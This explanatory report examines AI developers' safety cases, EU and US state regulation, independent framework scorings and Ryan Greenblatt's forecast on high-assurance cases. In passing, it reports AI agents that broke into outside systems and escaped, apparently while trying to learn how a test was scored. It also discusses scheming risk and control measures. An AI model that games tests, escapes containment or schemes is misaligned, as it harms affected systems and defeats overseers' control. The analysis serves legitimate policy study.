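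On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the office asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which cases had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that Brussels still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

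Under the Code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when it learns that its model was involved. The deadline therefore cannot ensure that breaches are found promptly. Anthropic found its January breach only in August, so the deadline would have run from August. A company that searches its records thoroughly will have more to report than one that does not look.

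Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow. When she spoke on 9 November, the Commission had not announced any fine or any finding that either company had broken the law.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and describe how far outsiders were involved. Developers do not have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable or hire an auditor. OpenAI uses the same reports for California and the EU, so the EU requirement to justify a release may improve what Californians can read. However, only the AI Office is entitled to the full text.

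New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, resembles California's law. Both require developers to publish how they manage severe risks but do not require them to defend the result. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

Illinois's law adds an outside auditor, which California's and New York's laws lack. The audit's value will depend on what the auditor is asked to judge. If the auditor only checks whether a company followed its published framework, a company with a weak framework could pass. To act as an external reviewer, the auditor would also have to judge whether the framework was good enough. That judgement would need a written argument from the developer, which neither California nor New York requires.

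## How the cases compare

The table below applies the five tests to the six documents or rules that come closest to a safety case. "Unseen" means that outsiders cannot judge whether a test is met because the company has apparently published no such case. External testing has no row because its results are used as evidence in someone else's case. The marks are judgements, and another reader might reasonably place several of them one step higher or lower.

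| Document or rule | Stated claim | Structured argument | Evidence, including counter-evidence | Independent challenge | A decision depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safeguards report for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Partly: names the threat and the attackers, gives no probability | Yes: explains how the layers limit universal jailbreaks | Partly: Anthropic had missed the unfiltered contractor platforms | No: Anthropic judged its own argument | Yes: Anthropic released the model under the ASL-3 Standard |
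| Anthropic's Risk Report, August 2026 | Partly: rates the risk "low", with no scale | Yes: eight numbered claims | Partly: much bad news, but the public text lacks the most informative incident | Partly: METR reviewed two chapters after publication, one from the text alone | No: no rule turns on the rating |
| OpenAI's training safety cases, from September 2026 | Unseen: the guidelines set no limit on risk | Unseen | Unseen | Partly: a colleague writes a dissent, and outsiders test some related claims | Partly: senior leaders can veto a run, if OpenAI follows its own recommendation |
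| Google DeepMind's safety cases, required since February 2025 | Partly: risk must be "acceptable", with no number | Unseen | Unseen, though the Gemini 4 Argon report contains tests and some awkward results | No: the framework requires no outside critic | Partly: release needs approval, further training does not |
| The cyber template, 2024 | Partly: leaves "unacceptable" undefined | Yes: a full tree of claims | No: the model is hypothetical, though the template lists eight ways it could fail | Yes: other researchers have attacked it in print | No: no known release rests on it |
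| The EU Model Report, a duty under the Code of Practice | Partly: the developer sets its own criteria | Yes, on paper: a justification and the conditions under which it fails | Yes, on paper: full results and samples go to the AI Office | Partly: outside testers, but the AI Office may get the report on release day | Partly: the developer must stop if it finds the risk unacceptable |

None of the six cases includes a numerical limit on the harm its author would accept. They differ most in how much power they have to stop training or release. Anthropic's August argument and the cyber template are public, but no release depends on either. OpenAI's and Google's cases are supposed to determine whether a training run or release goes ahead, but outsiders cannot read them. Anthropic published its safeguards report for Claude Opus 4 and acted on it, but this caused no delay because the safeguards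 were ready.

An obvious explanation for this split is commercial, although that is only a guess about motive. If a company published a case and tied a release to it, anyone who found a flaw could demand a delay. The EU Model Report avoids this because the full argument goes to a regulator and not to the public. It scores best in the table, but the scores rate the rule itself, and the public cannot check how well developers follow it.

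### What the independent scorings measure

Several groups have compared the developers' policies more systematically, though they mostly scored the policies rather than the safety arguments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements appear in the policies of twelve companies. None of the nine is an argument that the safeguards are sufficient. All twelve policies describe safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions for halting development. Only seven say the company will try to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it.

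*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on how fully and firmly their frameworks describe each practice, but not on whether the practice is well designed. It used 65 criteria from SaferAI's 2025 framework, which adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with commitments worded as "may" scoring lower than those worded as "will". The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

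Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would reach 51%, the average of 47% for identifying risks, 28% for analysing them, 54% for treating them and 75% for governance. The low score for analysis is the most informative, because analysis includes saying how much risk is acceptable and setting thresholds to match. A developer can copy a board risk committee from a rival or a bank, but no rival has a good statement of acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet.

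The people who scored the frameworks all worked at SaferAI, including Siméon Campos, who wrote the 2023 critique, so the low scores on risk limits are partly his original objection expressed as numbers. SaferAI had also helped write the third-placed framework, from the Emirati company G42. The score for Anthropic is for version 2.2 of its policy, which predates the February 2026 rewrite.

The most recent scoring is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. The table compares the companies' framework grades with those in the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), and with the SaferAI scores.

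| Company | SaferAI score, December 2025 | Institute's grade, December 2025 | Institute's grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

The two scorings agree on the leaders, but they are not independent, because the institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates worried about advanced AI, so another panel might have graded less harshly.

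Anthropic's grade rose even though one reviewer in the same edition wrote that its retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel valued the new policy's detail, including its threat modelling and external reviews, and each reviewer decided how to weigh this against the lost promise to pause. A company can therefore earn a better grade with a longer, more careful document that commits it to less. The institute's reviewers also judged that Google had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, but METR's December tally still lists Google among the eight companies with conditions for halting development.

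All these scores rate companies' documents, which can differ from their conduct. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing test results. On cyber tests, Grok 4 also exceeded capability thresholds set in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, published a month after the model, left those thresholds out. Conversely, a company with strong internal practice and little published detail would score badly.

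The events of 2026 also fit the scores poorly. The companies whose models broke into outside systems were Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest scorers. This does not show that their frameworks made things worse, because they also ran some of the most capable models, and they searched for breaches and disclosed them. The Future of Life Institute collected its evidence up to 3 June, before anyone knew of the breaches. It did find one relevant weakness by asking about conduct. OpenAI told it that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and the July attack came from inside the company.

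Scoring conduct would require checking whether each company did what its framework says. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, notes that few outsiders have assessed compliance and that no standardised external audits exist. The regular outside review in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered only procedure, so the reviewer could confirm that staff wrote a report on time without assessing whether the report was right.

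### What drove the changes

A score also doesn't show whether a framework has become stronger or weaker over time. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute traced 710 commitments through twelve framework revisions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes by a strict standard and 30% by a lenient one. By the strict standard, they failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened commitments and 52% of those that strengthened them.

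The 75% figure should be read with some caution. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who had designed the scheme, settled the doubtful cases. Nobody else coded the changes independently. A change that tightened a commitment in one respect and loosened it in another counted as a weakening. Every commitment has equal weight, so dropping a reporting detail counts as much as dropping a promise to pause. However, the figure seems to leave out the largest retreat. Zhu treated Anthropic's recent revisions as fully disclosed, because the company publishes a marked-up copy of each, and traced only one minor revision among them.

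The movement towards safety cases therefore happened while many individual commitments were weakening. The table lists the main steps and what came before each.

| Date | Step towards safety cases | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic requires staff to argue that a model is safely below each threshold | Its first-year review, which found four shortfalls against fixed rules |
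| February 2025 | Google DeepMind requires a safety case before release at critical levels for misuse | The deadline companies had accepted at Seoul, a week away |
| April 2025 | OpenAI introduces Safeguards Reports | Its conclusion that repeating capability tests with safeguards in place was misleading |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind extends its rule to some internal use | The start of EU duties seven weeks earlier, though no stated link |
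| October 2025 | Anthropic publishes its pilot sabotage report | Preparation for a duty its policy might later impose |
| February 2026 | Anthropic adopts "strong arguments" and regular risk reports | Growing difficulty in ruling out its research threshold, and competition |
| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a framework that calls for written justifications and the conditions under which they may fail | The EU Code and California's SB 53 |
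| August 2026 | Anthropic raises its rating of misalignment risk | The breaches it had disclosed two weeks earlier |
| September 2026 | OpenAI publishes guidelines for training safety cases | The July attack, and another escape eight days earlier |
| November 2026 | OpenAI says that it uses safety cases and signs agreements with outside assessors | The same incidents, and Altman's September pledge on access |

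Learning inside the companies explains the early steps well. Between October 2024 and October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI found that fixed scores and repeated tests did not show what they wanted to know, and moved towards written reasoning. But learning is hard to tell apart from convenience when a company relaxes a rule it has just failed to meet, as Anthropic did with its testing interval. Learning also does not explain why the companies still have no number for acceptable risk, even though critics raised the issue in October 2023.

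Zhu's findings are also hard to explain as simple learning. If the staff who write a changelog merely overlook changes outside their own work, they should omit strengthened and weakened commitments about equally often. The gap between the two fits better with an organisation that keeps up an appearance of stability while its practice changes, though the data cannot show what anyone intended.

The law's influence is clearest in the documents that companies wrote for regulators. OpenAI's May framework covers manipulation again, after the company dropped it a year earlier. In its separate compliance framework, Anthropic promises a changelog with reasons within 30 days of a material update, and Zhu observes that this follows the California statute almost word for word. Both companies kept their own policies alongside the legal documents. Neither California nor the EU requires a developer to list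 every commitment it changes, so a company can comply by explaining a revision in general terms.

Governments also acted in ways unrelated to safety cases. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026, citing national security. The order stopped a model faster than any framework had, but it rested on export controls, so Anthropic could have received it even with a better safety argument.

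Incidents best explain the costly steps. OpenAI halted work as soon as it had traced the July attack, and published its guidelines while training was paused after the September escape. The guidelines cover training, where that escape happened. The timing is not conclusive, because the European Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August, in the middle of these events. An incident still explains a response within days better than a legal deadline known years in advance does. Anthropic's delay in November is the main exception, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

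Developers gave competition as the reason for their largest retreats. OpenAI (in April 2025) and Google allowed themselves to lower their safeguard requirements depending on what rivals do, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause rather than fall behind less careful developers. One of the institute's reviewers described the shared rule as "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

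Companies gave different reasons, or none, for other retreats. Anthropic cited complexity when it dropped its promise to define ASL-4 tests, and OpenAI removed persuasion because it no longer fitted the scope of its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that Google and xAI had weakened some commitments without clear justification, whereas Anthropic had published a long explanation of its rewrite. Explaining a change lets outsiders dispute the reasoning, though the commitment is still weakened or removed.

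### Greenblatt's forecast

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, predicted much of this in early 2025. He put the chance that AI companies would succeed in making high-assurance safety cases below 20% if, by early 2029, they build and use AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. He defined a high-assurance safety case as an auditable argument that the company's activities carry a very low existential risk, perhaps under 0.25% over the company's lifetime, though he had some sympathy for a 1% limit.

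One of his reasons was security. The most capable states would want to steal such a system, so a convincing case would have to show that the system was protected against their highest-priority operations, the top level of RAND's scale. He doubted that any company could manage this in four years without crippling its productivity.

The other main obstacle was scheming. Greenblatt thought that if all the evidence came out well, he might lower his estimate of the chance that a system was scheming to about 3%, and he gave that outcome a probability of about 15%. A developer would then need to cut the risk by a further factor of about 12 to reach 0.25%. He thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that control measures could not deliver even a tenfold cut without becoming too burdensome, and a tenfold cut would leave 0.3%. He acknowledged that his estimates depend heavily on how likely someone thinks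 scheming is before seeing any evidence. Someone who starts with a much lower estimate would find the scheming part easier, but would still have to solve security.

He also considered whether AI systems could do the missing safety work themselves. On optimistic assumptions, one year with systems that triple the pace of research and another with systems that multiply it by ten would add about six years' worth of work, after allowing for delays. Five of those years would come from the more powerful systems, which would need safety cases of their own before anyone could trust their work.

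He expected no company to pause alone until it had such a case. The necessary pause would last many years, and the company would lose its place at the frontier. He did not think a comparatively responsible company should pause alone in this way, because it could do more good by continuing to compete. He allowed for exceptions, including strong government action, coordination between companies and blatant evidence of danger, such as an AI system caught trying to escape.

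The conditions Greenblatt describes have not yet arisen, so the events of 2026 can only test his reasons. Anthropic's February rewrite supports him most clearly, since the company adopted nearly the same argument against pausing alone. Security also looks much as he feared. Anthropic's plan for new kinds of weapon falls short of RAND's security level 4, and Greenblatt requires level 5. The problem of trusting AI to check AI has already appeared in a milder form, in Anthropic's use of Claude to search for Claude's own breaches.

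The incidents tested his exception for blatant evidence. OpenAI's agents escaped and the company stopped, but only for days or weeks, and nothing indicates that it had to complete a high-assurance case before it resumed. That pause and Anthropic's, which lasted at least six weeks, fit his prediction that companies would spend little time on safety delays. The agents were apparently trying to learn how a test was scored, so the attack was weaker evidence of deliberate scheming than he had in mind.

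Greenblatt was less right about what companies would say. In early 2025 he noted that few had publicly said slowing down might be good, and almost none showed interest in coordinating. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped under the same verifiable terms. In the autumn, Amodei and Altman went further and asked for common limits. Coordination is therefore a little more plausible than Greenblatt allowed, but the only agreement the companies signed, the White House accord, has no legal force.

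### Whether a partial argument helps

If high assurance is out of reach for now, developers can still write weaker arguments. Defenders of the published sketches think such arguments are worth having because even an imperfect case makes a developer reason more carefully and shows critics where to look. Anthropic's reports offer some support for this. METR could object to the staff survey, and Redwood Research to the claim about unknown tendencies, because Anthropic had published the basis for its conclusions and not just a rating.

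Assurance engineers answer that a partial safety case can give false confidence. According to Feakins and colleagues, established safety cases combine a structured argument with an assessment of how much confidence it deserves and a process that continues throughout the system's life. A developer that adopts only the structure appears to follow the method but skips much of the checking. Long experience with safety cases does not remove the danger. The British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, yet the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft failed some forty years later.

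The engineers can also cite an AI example. In February 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 "very low" ratings before the company knew of the January breach. The ratings may still have been correct, but readers had more confidence in them than Anthropic's knowledge justified.

Greenblatt's view falls between these positions. He preferred plain risk analysis where development would probably continue whatever a safety case concluded. He worried that people would build tests that could support a safety case if the results were good but would change nobody's actions if they were bad. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" fits that description, since it changed nothing that the policy requires. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra does not, because OpenAI acted on a bad test result, and it did so without a published safety case.

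On this evidence, the ratings cause more false confidence than the arguments do. A reader who relied on the "very low" rating in February could not have discovered the January breach. When Anthropic disclosed the breach in September, anyone who had followed the eight claims in August could tell that it weakened those about known misbehaviour and about catching harm in time.
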